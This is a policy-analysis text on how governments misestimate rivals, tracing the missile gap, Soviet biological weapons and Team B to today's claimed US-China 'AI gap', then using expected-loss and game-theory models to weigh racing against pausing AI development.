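Soon after the missile gap, US forecasts began to underestimate Soviet forces instead of overestimating them. Wohlstetter, whose objection to the idea of an arms race came up earlier, went through the US defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers that had reached its target date. There were 51, each with a low and a high figure. The actual number was above the midpoint in 49 cases and above the high figure in 42.

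The next table, from Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, gives the average forecast as a percentage of what the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Weapon | Forecasts | Low figure | Midpoint | High figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 53% | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine missile launchers | 15 | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 85% | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 67% | 77% | 87% |

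These percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because much of each total already existed or was under construction when the secretary made the forecast. When Wohlstetter counted only the launchers still to come, the midpoint forecast for ICBMs was a third of the actual increase.

Officials had learned from the missile gap that they exaggerated Soviet strength, and they overcorrected by underestimating the build-up that followed. Many also thought that the Soviet Union needed only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, as a popular American theory of deterrence held. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said there was no sign that it wanted a force as large as America's. The Soviet force grew from 340 ICBMs to 720 between October 1966 and October 1967, and it later overtook the American one. Observers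 kept mistaking pauses in construction for the end of the build-up, though bad weather or a change of model could explain them.

The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent mistakes would be. They come from one department over one decade, many cover the same missiles in successive years, and a single wrong belief about Soviet aims could have made them all wrong. They still refute the claim, common in the early 1970s, that Washington always exaggerated.

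The United States did not respond to the low forecasts by building more missiles, and its spending on strategic forces fell. But an underestimate can also lead to wasteful spending. Wohlstetter writes in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* that the United States began expensive defences against Soviet bombers in the early 1950s, partly because planners assumed the country would not face ICBMs before the late 1960s. The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in 1957.

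### Secret biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most relevant case for anyone considering a pause, because the United States had already stopped its own. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its work, much of it at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

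American officials suspected cheating, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

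The treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The United States could accept the risk of being deceived because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused its AI work while a rival secretly continued might have no such substitute.

### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles helped persuade conservatives that the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the agency's own analysts and write a competing assessment. His predecessor had refused a similar proposal. Of the three panels, the one on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

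The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. In Pipes's view, the CIA wrongly assumed that Soviet planners shared the American planners' belief that nobody could win a nuclear war. This was a serious point, and Soviet military doctrine did call for fighting such a war to the best advantage. But the political scientist Richard Betts has argued that the panel confused how the Soviet military would fight a war with whether Soviet leaders wanted one. There was much evidence that those leaders badly wanted to avoid one.

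Team B repeated the 1950s error of overestimating Soviet weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had only 235. Raymond Garthoff, a Brookings Institution scholar who studied the declassified records, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong and that its corrections had always made the danger look greater. Someone leaked Team B's findings soon after the 1976 election, and they became an argument for the arms build-up of the following decade.

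Asking outsiders to challenge an estimate is still a good idea. The main fault was the choice of panelists, who all already believed that the CIA was underrating the threat. A second panel of people who thought the CIA too alarmist would have tested the estimate from both sides.

### Why famous failures give no error rate

These cases don't show how often governments' estimates are wrong, or whether governments usually exaggerate. They are famous because the estimates were badly wrong and had large consequences, and historians have little reason to write about a forecast that came true. We can still learn a lot from these cases about why estimates go wrong.

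Even a single forecast is hard to assess. A general who gives a 70% chance of victory and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. As Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the usual remedy is to score many judgements together and check whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Miller (2021) checked the accuracy of American assessments of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Of 199 testable judgements made between 1957 and 1966, close to 80% were right. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows that this share rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Outcomes that the analysts had treated as certain happened only 43% of the time in the first two years, but 94% of the time from 1960 onwards. Most of the early errors were false alarms about countries such as Canada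 and Japan, and Miller thinks the analysts improved by learning from them.

These figures cannot be carried over to AI. Many of the judgements were about friendly countries, and they concerned intentions, not how fast a rival was advancing. Another 54 judgements used words such as "might" and were too vague to score.

*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, may be more relevant. It concludes that the agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. Two countries are a small sample, but nearly everyone in Washington who estimates Chinese AI progress expects a race.

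### The "AI gap"

Belfield and Ruhl wrote their 2022 article partly to warn against repeating the missile gap with AI. They thought software was especially prone to such scares because it is hard for outsiders to check and, as Missy Cummings had argued, a country can fake it. They called some Washington warnings about an "AI gap" frothy. The United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent, and more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed after graduating. Belfield and Ruhl still wanted more intelligence on rivals, and a calmer reading of it.

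Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave senators a similar warning in December 2023. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, he said that exaggerated claims about AI and confusion about what other countries' armed forces had achieved were feeding "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". Each side might rush untested systems into use because it believed the other was doing so.

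Shanahan was not arguing for a pause, and used the same testimony to ask for much more military spending on AI and to insist that the United States "cannot afford to slow down". Shanahan also rejected the idea that America had lost the race, since China's army was having similar trouble putting AI to use. Shanahan wanted talks with China and a continuously updated comparison of the two countries' AI, which would be useful under any policy.

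In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI in the first recommendation of its annual report. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Critics quickly pointed out that the report gave no evidence for this. In 793 pages it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it. It also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The critics saw another missile gap, with a frightening claim about a rival leading straight to a crash programme. Naming the programme after the Manhattan Project helped their case, because the original project had raced against a German effort that had largely stopped.

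The mistakes about ChatGPT make the report look careless but are weak evidence about China. The lack of evidence for a national AGI project matters more, because a commission whose job is to look for Chinese threats would presumably have used good public evidence of one if it had found any. It could not have printed secret evidence, though, and Beijing could have changed course since. In March 2026 China's new five-year plan said the country would "explore development paths" for general AI. But the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led project would probably require, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

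### Who gains from each estimate

Sam Altman of OpenAI made an earlier version of the commission's claim, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. In 2017 he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

A frightening estimate can help an AI company win public money and avoid regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of proposals including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

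Military suppliers and the armed services benefit too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, González (2024) studied the five largest military contracts with major technology firms from 2018 to 2022. According to Common Dreams, the contracts' ceilings totaled at least $53 billion, though a ceiling is the most the government may spend, not what it has spent.

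Officials can also have career reasons to see a threat. They don't want to have dismissed a danger that turns out to be real, and an office that watches China is easier to fund when China seems to be catching up.

Reassuring estimates also benefit some groups. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided. Its case is easier to make if officials don't think those chips will end America's lead. An administration can present a large lead as proof that its policies work. Advocates of a pause benefit too, because a pause sacrifices little if China is far behind or isn't racing. Even armed services can benefit from a calmer doctrine. In 1957 Navy analysts argued that the country needed only a limited number of nuclear weapons, aimed at cities. Wohlstetter noticed that they also foresaw a growing role for ships and soldiers in the same study.

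These interests are often hard to trace. Transformer, whose article argues that the race story is overblown, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded two research centres that, according to the article, appear to have shaped the Biden administration's efforts to keep China behind. The same estimate can also be used to support opposite policies. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's AI rules. Someone else could argue that a close race is a reason for a treaty, because neither side could count on winning.

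Someone's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false, as the Army and Navy's low missile estimates showed. It is more useful to ask what evidence they have offered and whether they would have published the opposite result.

### Missiles and models

The missile gap dispute ended once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show that the hundreds of launchers in the Air Force's estimate did not exist. Photographs cannot show what an internal AI model can do. AI ability has to be inferred from test scores, which depend on the choice of tests, or from chips, which can be put to many uses, so an argument about an AI gap could go on much longer.

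In another respect, analysts are better off than they were in 1959. They can download many of the best Chinese models and test them within days, whereas they could not obtain a Soviet missile and fire it. Similar access to Soviet missiles would have exposed Khrushchev's boast about producing them "like sausages". A false alarm about released models should therefore be short-lived, but one about a secret project could last for years.

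Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. If a spy stole missile plans, the Soviet Union still had to build a factory and a launch site, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it. A theft could therefore make a correct estimate of China's ability out of date within a day.

The comparison is weakest on the harm haste can do. Surplus Minutemen wasted money and frightened Soviet leaders, but a missile in its silo did no harm unless someone launched it. An advanced AI system that a company has tested too little could cause a disaster through ordinary use, or while helping to build its successor. If so, the same exaggeration of a rival's progress would be more dangerous now than in 1960. Belfield and Ruhl would add that the missile race also did harm, because it hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

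The time it takes to correct a wrong estimate makes the problem worse. The agencies took about three years to correct their estimates of the bomber gap and four to correct those of the missile gap. The main dispute about AI is over a lead of several months, so a government could make its decision and face the results long before anyone found the error.

During the missile gap scare of 1960, Americans feared that they were behind, whereas the United States now claims to be ahead and worries about how long that will last. It was in the same position between 1945 and 1949, so the Soviet bomb is in several ways a better comparison. Analysts then expected export controls and a shortage of uranium to slow the Soviets, much as some now expect a shortage of chips to slow China. But the Soviets managed with low-grade ore, and DeepSeek managed with far fewer chips than Meta. Both followers knew that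 the goal was achievable and could learn from the leader through theft or published work.

This comparison also has limits. The Soviet Union needed only enough uranium for one bomb, because a single test would end the American monopoly. In AI, the leader keeps improving its models, and a country short of chips may match last year's model without being able to run thousands of automated researchers. Still, the calcium shipments show that when direct evidence suggests a rival has more of a resource than estimated, the estimate may be wrong.

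### Forecasts that China has beaten

Chinese developers have kept doing better than sceptics expected, which gives people who take the "AI gap" seriously a good reply to the missile gap story. R1 and Kimi K3 surprised analysts, and GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks months sooner than the general trend had implied. The advantages Belfield and Ruhl listed in 2022 were real, but they have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind.

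Similar complaints about China's armed forces are older. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategy, told The Washington Times (2021) that China's military had exceeded American estimates more consistently than any other recent rival's, including the Soviet Union's. Hinote was talking about hypersonic and nuclear weapons, not AI, and spoke for a service that wanted money to counter them. The Air Force has a history of exaggerating threats, but it has sometimes been right, as it was in the 1960s.

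This reply has the same selection problem as the historical cases. Chinese models that arrive early make headlines, so people remember them better than the ones that disappoint. Nobody seems to have collected dated forecasts of Chinese AI progress and scored them all, as Wohlstetter did for missile forecasts. The measured lag has also shrunk less than the surprises suggest, from an average of seven months before 2026 to about six now. So far, both the people who expected chip controls to leave China years behind and those who announced that it had caught up have been wrong.

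The surprises also concern what Chinese companies can build, whereas the commission's claim was about what the Chinese government is trying to do. A strong model from Moonshot or Z.ai is not evidence of a national project to build AGI, but it does mean China would need less time to catch up if Beijing started one.

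## What it costs to overestimate or underestimate a rival

Governments have misjudged rivals in both directions, and the two mistakes do different harm. An overestimate can lead a government to rush needlessly, and an underestimate can lead it to finish second. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that building it too fast "is reckless". A short calculation shows how likely it must be that the rival is close before racing becomes the better choice.

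### When racing has the lower expected loss

In this example, which uses fictional numbers, a government must choose whether to race or hold back before it knows if its rival is near or far. A disaster is a loss of 100 units, and a rival's victory is a loss of 40. Racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Against a near rival, the government always wins if it races and loses half the time if it holds back. Against a far rival, it wins whether it races or holds back.

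The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Racing has an expected loss of 10 units (10% of 100) wherever the rival is. Holding back has an expected loss of 20 units (half of 40) if the rival is near and zero if it is far. The table leaves out any risk of disaster that exists whichever choice the government makes.

| Choice | Rival is near | Rival is far |
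|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 10 |
| Hold back | 20 | 0 |

If the probability of a near rival is p, holding back has an expected loss of 20p. This equals the 10 units from racing when p is 50%. More generally, let r be the disaster risk that racing adds, D the cost of a disaster, q the chance that holding back against a near rival loses the race, and L the cost of the rival's victory. Racing has the lower expected loss when:

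p > rD / (qL)

The threshold depends heavily on the added risk. If racing adds only 2 points, the threshold falls to 2/20, or 10%, and the government should race at any probability above that, even if the rival is probably far behind. If racing adds 20 points, the threshold is 100%. Racing is then no better than pausing even if the government is certain that the rival is near, and worse if it is less than certain.

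Two of the assumptions make a large difference. The first is that racing guarantees victory. If racing only cuts the chance of losing to a near rival from 50% to 30%, it avoids an average loss of 8 units but adds one of 10, so it is a mistake even against a rival known to be near. The second is that a rival that wins won't cause the disaster itself. If a careless rival did so after 30% of its victories, the average loss from its winning would rise from 40 to 58 units, and the threshold for racing would fall from 50% to about 34%.

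### Regret and the value of better intelligence

Decision theorists measure a mistake by its regret, the extra loss compared with the best choice for the true situation. A government that races because it overestimated a far rival loses 10 units when it could have lost none. One that holds back because it underestimated a near rival loses 20 when it could have lost 10. Both mistakes have a regret of 10, so the threshold is 50%.

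| Disaster risk added by racing | Regret from overestimating | Regret from underestimating | Threshold for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| 10 points | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 points | 20 | 0 | 100% |

In the 2-point case, underestimating the rival is nine times as bad as overestimating it. A government that put the chance of a near rival at 15% should therefore race, though 85% of the time it would later learn that the rival had been far away. The decision would still have been right given what the government knew, even if historians might call it another missile gap.

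Officials should account for the difference in harm between overestimating and underestimating a rival when they decide whether to race, and analysts should leave it out of their estimates. For example, an analyst might think there is an 8% chance that the rival is near but report 15%, because missing a real threat would be worse than a false alarm. If officials have already allowed for that by setting their threshold for racing at 10%, they will race when the analyst's real estimate would have led them to hold back.

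The same arithmetic can be used to value intelligence about the rival. If there is a 50% chance that the rival is near, the government expects to lose 10 units whether it races or holds back. If it could first find out whether the rival is near or far, it would race against a near rival and lose 10 units, or hold back against a far one and lose nothing, for an average loss of 5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5 units, as much as a safety measure that cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points.

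Information is worth less to a government that is already fairly sure. Perfect information is worth 2 units if the government puts the chance of a near rival at 20%, and 1 unit if it puts the chance at 90%. Real intelligence is imperfect, and a report that is right 80% of the time is worth 3 units to a government that puts the chance at 50%. The same report is worth nothing to a government that puts it at 20%, because a report that the rival is near would only raise the estimate to 50%, where racing and holding back are equally good. If racing adds 20 points of risk, no report about the rival has any value, since the government should hold back whether or not the rival is near.

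### How long a pause can last

A government that pauses also has to decide for how long. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 14 months. For pauses within that range, the chance that the rival overtakes during a pause of m months is (m − 2)/12, which is about 8% for a 3-month pause and 50% for an 8-month pause. The average lead is 8 months, so a government that paused for as long as its best estimate of the lead would have a 50% chance of being behind when it restarted.

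Each month after the second adds about 8 percentage points to the chance of being overtaken. If being overtaken means losing the race, a loss of 40 units, each extra month adds an expected loss of 3.3 units. The extra month is worth taking only if that month's safety work cuts the risk of disaster by more than 3.3 percentage points.

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by six points in the first month of a pause, five in the second, and so on down to one point in the sixth. The third month gains 4 units and loses 3.3, while the fourth gains only 3. The best pause is therefore about three months, which reduces the risk by 15 points.

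Now suppose better intelligence narrows the estimate of the lead to between six and ten months. The average is still eight months, but the best pause doubles to six months. The government can pause that long with no danger of being overtaken, and the reduction in risk rises to 21 points.

### A rival that learns from the leader

These calculations assume that the rival keeps up its pace when the leader stops, but a rival that depends on distillation or theft might be unable to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues for this reason that slowing American companies would also slow China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish China's "homegrown" capabilities, built with its own compute, talent and data, from those it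 gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

The economist Li Gan has worked out what this dependence would do to a lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, the time the follower needs to catch a leader that has stopped is:

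T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower gains from learning than from its own research when the leader stops.

A hypothetical follower gains one point of capability a month from its own research and 3.9 points from learning. It is 29 points behind, a gap it would close in six months at that pace. If the leader stops, the follower closes about 20 points in the next six months. By then it has less left to learn, so the last 9 points take another six months. Catching up therefore takes twelve months, twice as long as it would have at the follower's initial pace.

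This could change the advice substantially. If the range of 2 to 14 months was based on the rival's present pace, and the rival would take twice as long once the leader stopped, the true range would be 4 to 28 months. The rival could not then overtake the leader during a 3-month pause, and an 8-month pause would fail about 17% of the time instead of 50%. Suppose also that, in the earlier choice between racing and holding back, the rival's dependence cut the chance of losing to a near rival from 50% to 25%. The threshold would rise to 100%, and racing would not be the better choice under any estimate of the rival.

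The doubling is an assumption, however. Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and worked backwards from them. In the full version, where compute keeps growing, the two figures are consistent only if learning from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and kept pace using about half the leader's compute, it would catch a halted leader in six months, leaving no extra time for a pause.

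*America First*, a newsletter article from August 2026, makes the same case for an American slowdown but admits that the case is speculation. It calls for a measure of how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones. It also points out that companies could slow the release of new capabilities more than they slow their internal work. That would deprive the rival of models to copy while preserving the lead, though the companies would lose sales and would still have to prevent theft. Gan's calculation leaves out the possibility that a rival might change its own effort in response.

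A leader that is overtaken for a time can still win. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits for three years and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, less than four months after restarting. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower. A temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it to do something decisive.

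The benefit of a pause also depends on how the leader uses it. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of a disaster is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts this to 29% if the leader spends the time on safety research, but only to 71% if it uses all its compute to serve customers. Both results assume that the danger from each country ends when either one reaches the most advanced AI. If the follower's project remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the pause with safety research lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

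### When self-interest favours a moratorium

A rival government has to make the same choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each decide whether to race or pause on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically important mental work. They ask when a moratorium would serve each state's own interests. A state that races and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, and one that pauses never does. The result depends on four things:

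- the gap in capability between the two states
- enmity, or how bad it is for one state if the other wins safely
- the cost of a disaster compared with the value of winning safely
- decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning

The article's formulas can be applied to the fictional losses used above, 100 for a disaster and 40 for a rival's victory. In the more decisive of the article's two settings, two evenly matched states each win half the time if both pause. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time. Those extra 32 percentage points are worth 12.7 units, while the added disaster risk takes away 12.3. Racing is slightly better, so both states race.

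If a disaster meant a loss of more than about 104 units, neither state would gain by breaking a joint pause. Between that figure and about 395, each state would still race if it expected the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 395, each would pause even if it expected the other to race. Where luck matters more, racing improves a state's odds by less, so a joint pause holds once the loss reaches about 70.

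Suppose instead that one state is stronger and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. At a disaster cost of 100, in the more decisive setting, the stronger state does better to pause even if the other races, although its chance of winning falls to 62%. The weaker state does better to race. With the same costs, both states would race if they were level, so a government that misjudged the gap could choose the wrong policy.

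The model assumes that both governments know the gap exactly, so neither overestimates or underestimates its rival. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap for later work, but guess that it would make a moratorium easier to sustain. They base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, whose typical estimate for human extinction is around 5%, though many see at least a 10% chance of some outcome that bad. A state that "pauses" in their model can still win and runs no risk, so the pause is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban.

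Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are fair evidence of growing concern, but they don't show that governments now put the cost of a disaster above the model's threshold. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

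### Splitting up the incentive to race

In a second model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines why competing companies hurry. The model has three equal companies in one country, and Gan calculates how much risk one more month of delay would have to remove before a company accepted the delay. Risk is measured as cumulative hazard, the monthly chances of disaster added up over the whole period.

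Under a rule that set the same pace for all three companies, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it removed 0.25 percentage points of hazard, enough to make up for receiving the benefits a month later. For a company deciding alone, the delay would have to remove about 8.3 points, which Gan divides into three parts.

| Reason to hurry | Hazard a month's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| Wanting the benefits sooner | 0.25 points |
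| Ignoring the risk to the other companies | 0.50 points |
| Trying to win the market | 7.5 points |

The middle figure arises because a disaster destroys all three companies, but each counts only its own third of the damage. Each company therefore requires three times as much added safety to accept a month's delay, 0.75 points instead of 0.25. The last figure is the value of taking the prize from a competitor. A common rule that slows every company equally removes this motive because it leaves each company's chance of winning unchanged.

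In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of disaster on the way. Under the best shared rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If one company slows to that pace by itself, the chance of disaster falls by only 27% as much.

The 7.5 points rest on an assumption rather than a measurement of competition. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into research, then calculated how strong the contest had to be to explain that. The share of the extra danger that the contest causes also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in disaster risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the companies already count all the damage their own work might do closes 39%. The average of these two results falls from 65%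 to 44% if the chance of disaster from racing is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan's split describes companies, but it is also useful for thinking about a government. Only the contest part depends on how close the rival is. In Gan's formula for a contest between two competitors, a month's head start adds about 1.9 percentage points to the chance of winning when they are level, but only 0.7 points when one already has a 90% chance. A government that mistakes a distant rival for a close one would therefore overvalue each month of speed almost threefold. Competition among its own companies separately causes haste, and the government could reduce that with a common rule without knowing anything more about the rival.

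### Where expected-loss reasoning is weak

The calculations need a figure for the harm the rival's victory would do, and people disagree deeply about it. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for racing is 100% if the harm is 20 units, 50% if it is 40 and 25% if it is 80. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (May 2026) argues that the harm would be great because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

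In reply, the ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Anthropic assumes powerful AI is only about two years away and will spread through the economy and the armed forces almost at once. It complains that forecasters have been saying "two years" since at least 2017. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic makes the short timetable easier to believe, but it is little evidence of how fast an army could put a new model to use. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Better intelligence about Chinese models would not settle this dispute.

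Some losses are also permanent. An average is a good guide for an insurance company, which pays thousands of claims, but a government may face this choice only once. It might reasonably refuse a small chance of extinction even when accepting it gives a better average outcome. It could instead treat extinction as a much larger loss, but then the answer would depend on tiny probabilities. If a disaster counted as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points would be enough to rule out racing. Someone who considered a permanent world dictatorship equally bad could use the same method to justify racing.

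Because some losses are permanent, a government has reason to prefer choices that keep its other options open. It can usually end a pause, but it can't undo a disaster and may not be able to recover a lost lead. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate well later. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes setting thresholds for dangerous automated research in advance, with resources moving to other work only if a company crosses one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) favours steps that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. These proposals improve the government's position before it has to decide, but it must still choose whether to race or pause if a company crosses a threshold while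 a rival is close behind.

The hardest number to defend is the disaster risk that racing adds. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and strict regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping America ahead. Racing therefore adds about 35 percentage points, and at the fictional costs, no estimate of China's progress would justify that. For someone who puts the total risk at 5%, racing can add at most 5 points, so their threshold is 25% or lower. Two people could therefore agree about China and still disagree about whether to race.

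The risk also depends on how a government races or pauses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds through training, testing and a willingness to hold a model back. If better precautions cut the risk added by racing from 10 points to 4, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20%, and racing would be the better choice more often. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that precautions within one country can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

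A government that cannot estimate how much risk racing adds can still work out how much would change its decision. Rearranging the formula gives a break-even risk of pqL/D, which is 6 percentage points with the fictional costs and a 30% chance of a near rival. Racing is then the better choice only if it adds less than 6 points, so officials who disagree about racing have to argue about whether it does. If new intelligence raised the chance of a near rival to 60%, the break-even risk would double to 12 points.

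## How knowing a rival's capability changes the risks each side takes

Better intelligence can make a disaster more likely when the rival also reacts to what it learns. The earlier examples left out that reaction, so intelligence was never harmful in them, because a government could always ignore a report. If both sides discover that they are level, both may cut safety work to get ahead, and a disaster becomes more likely than if neither had known. If they discover that they are far apart, both may relax. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much a small advantage is worth.

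### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later researchers have extended. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

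For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7. The chance of disaster is then 50%, but it would have been 10% if the more careful team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward that rival. At enmity 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The fictional losses in the last section, 100 for a disaster and 40 for a rival's victory, correspond to an enmity of 0.4.

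Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an upper limit, called the capability range. With a range of 2, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The next table shows this equilibrium for two teams, where µ is the range and E is enmity. Safety cannot go above 1. The last column uses µ = 2 and E = 1.

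| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | µ / 2E | 0% |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (1 + E) | 33% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / E for the leader, who wins | 42% |

When the teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning goes up by half a point, but it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

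A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. A weak team is unlikely to win by being careful, so it loses little by taking risks, while a strong team will probably win and has more to lose. The average safety level is 50%, but the chance of disaster is only 33% because strong teams, which choose higher safety levels, win more often.

When both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. If the leader is ahead by 0.4 and chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could outscore it with a level just under 0.2. At enmity 1, the rival would prefer a 20% chance of success to losing, so the leader lowers its safety level to 0.4. The rival could then match it only by dropping its own safety level to zero, which would make a disaster certain.

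Some pairs of teams show why the extra knowledge does harm on average.

| Capabilities | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.3 and 0.2 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

The first pair are both very capable, and each would be careful if it thought it was probably ahead. Once they see how close they are, they give up nearly all their precautions. The second pair benefit from knowing each other's capability. In a quarter of races the gap is at least 1, which removes the risk completely. In another 19% the gap is under 0.2 and the risk is above 80%.

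These results depend on the settings.

| Range | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 38% | 76% | 59% |

In the last row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because precautions reduce performance so much, relative to differences in skill, that almost any team that knows only its own capability takes risks. With five teams instead of two, at the settings in the first row, the risk is 60% if the teams know nothing and 67% with either private or public knowledge.

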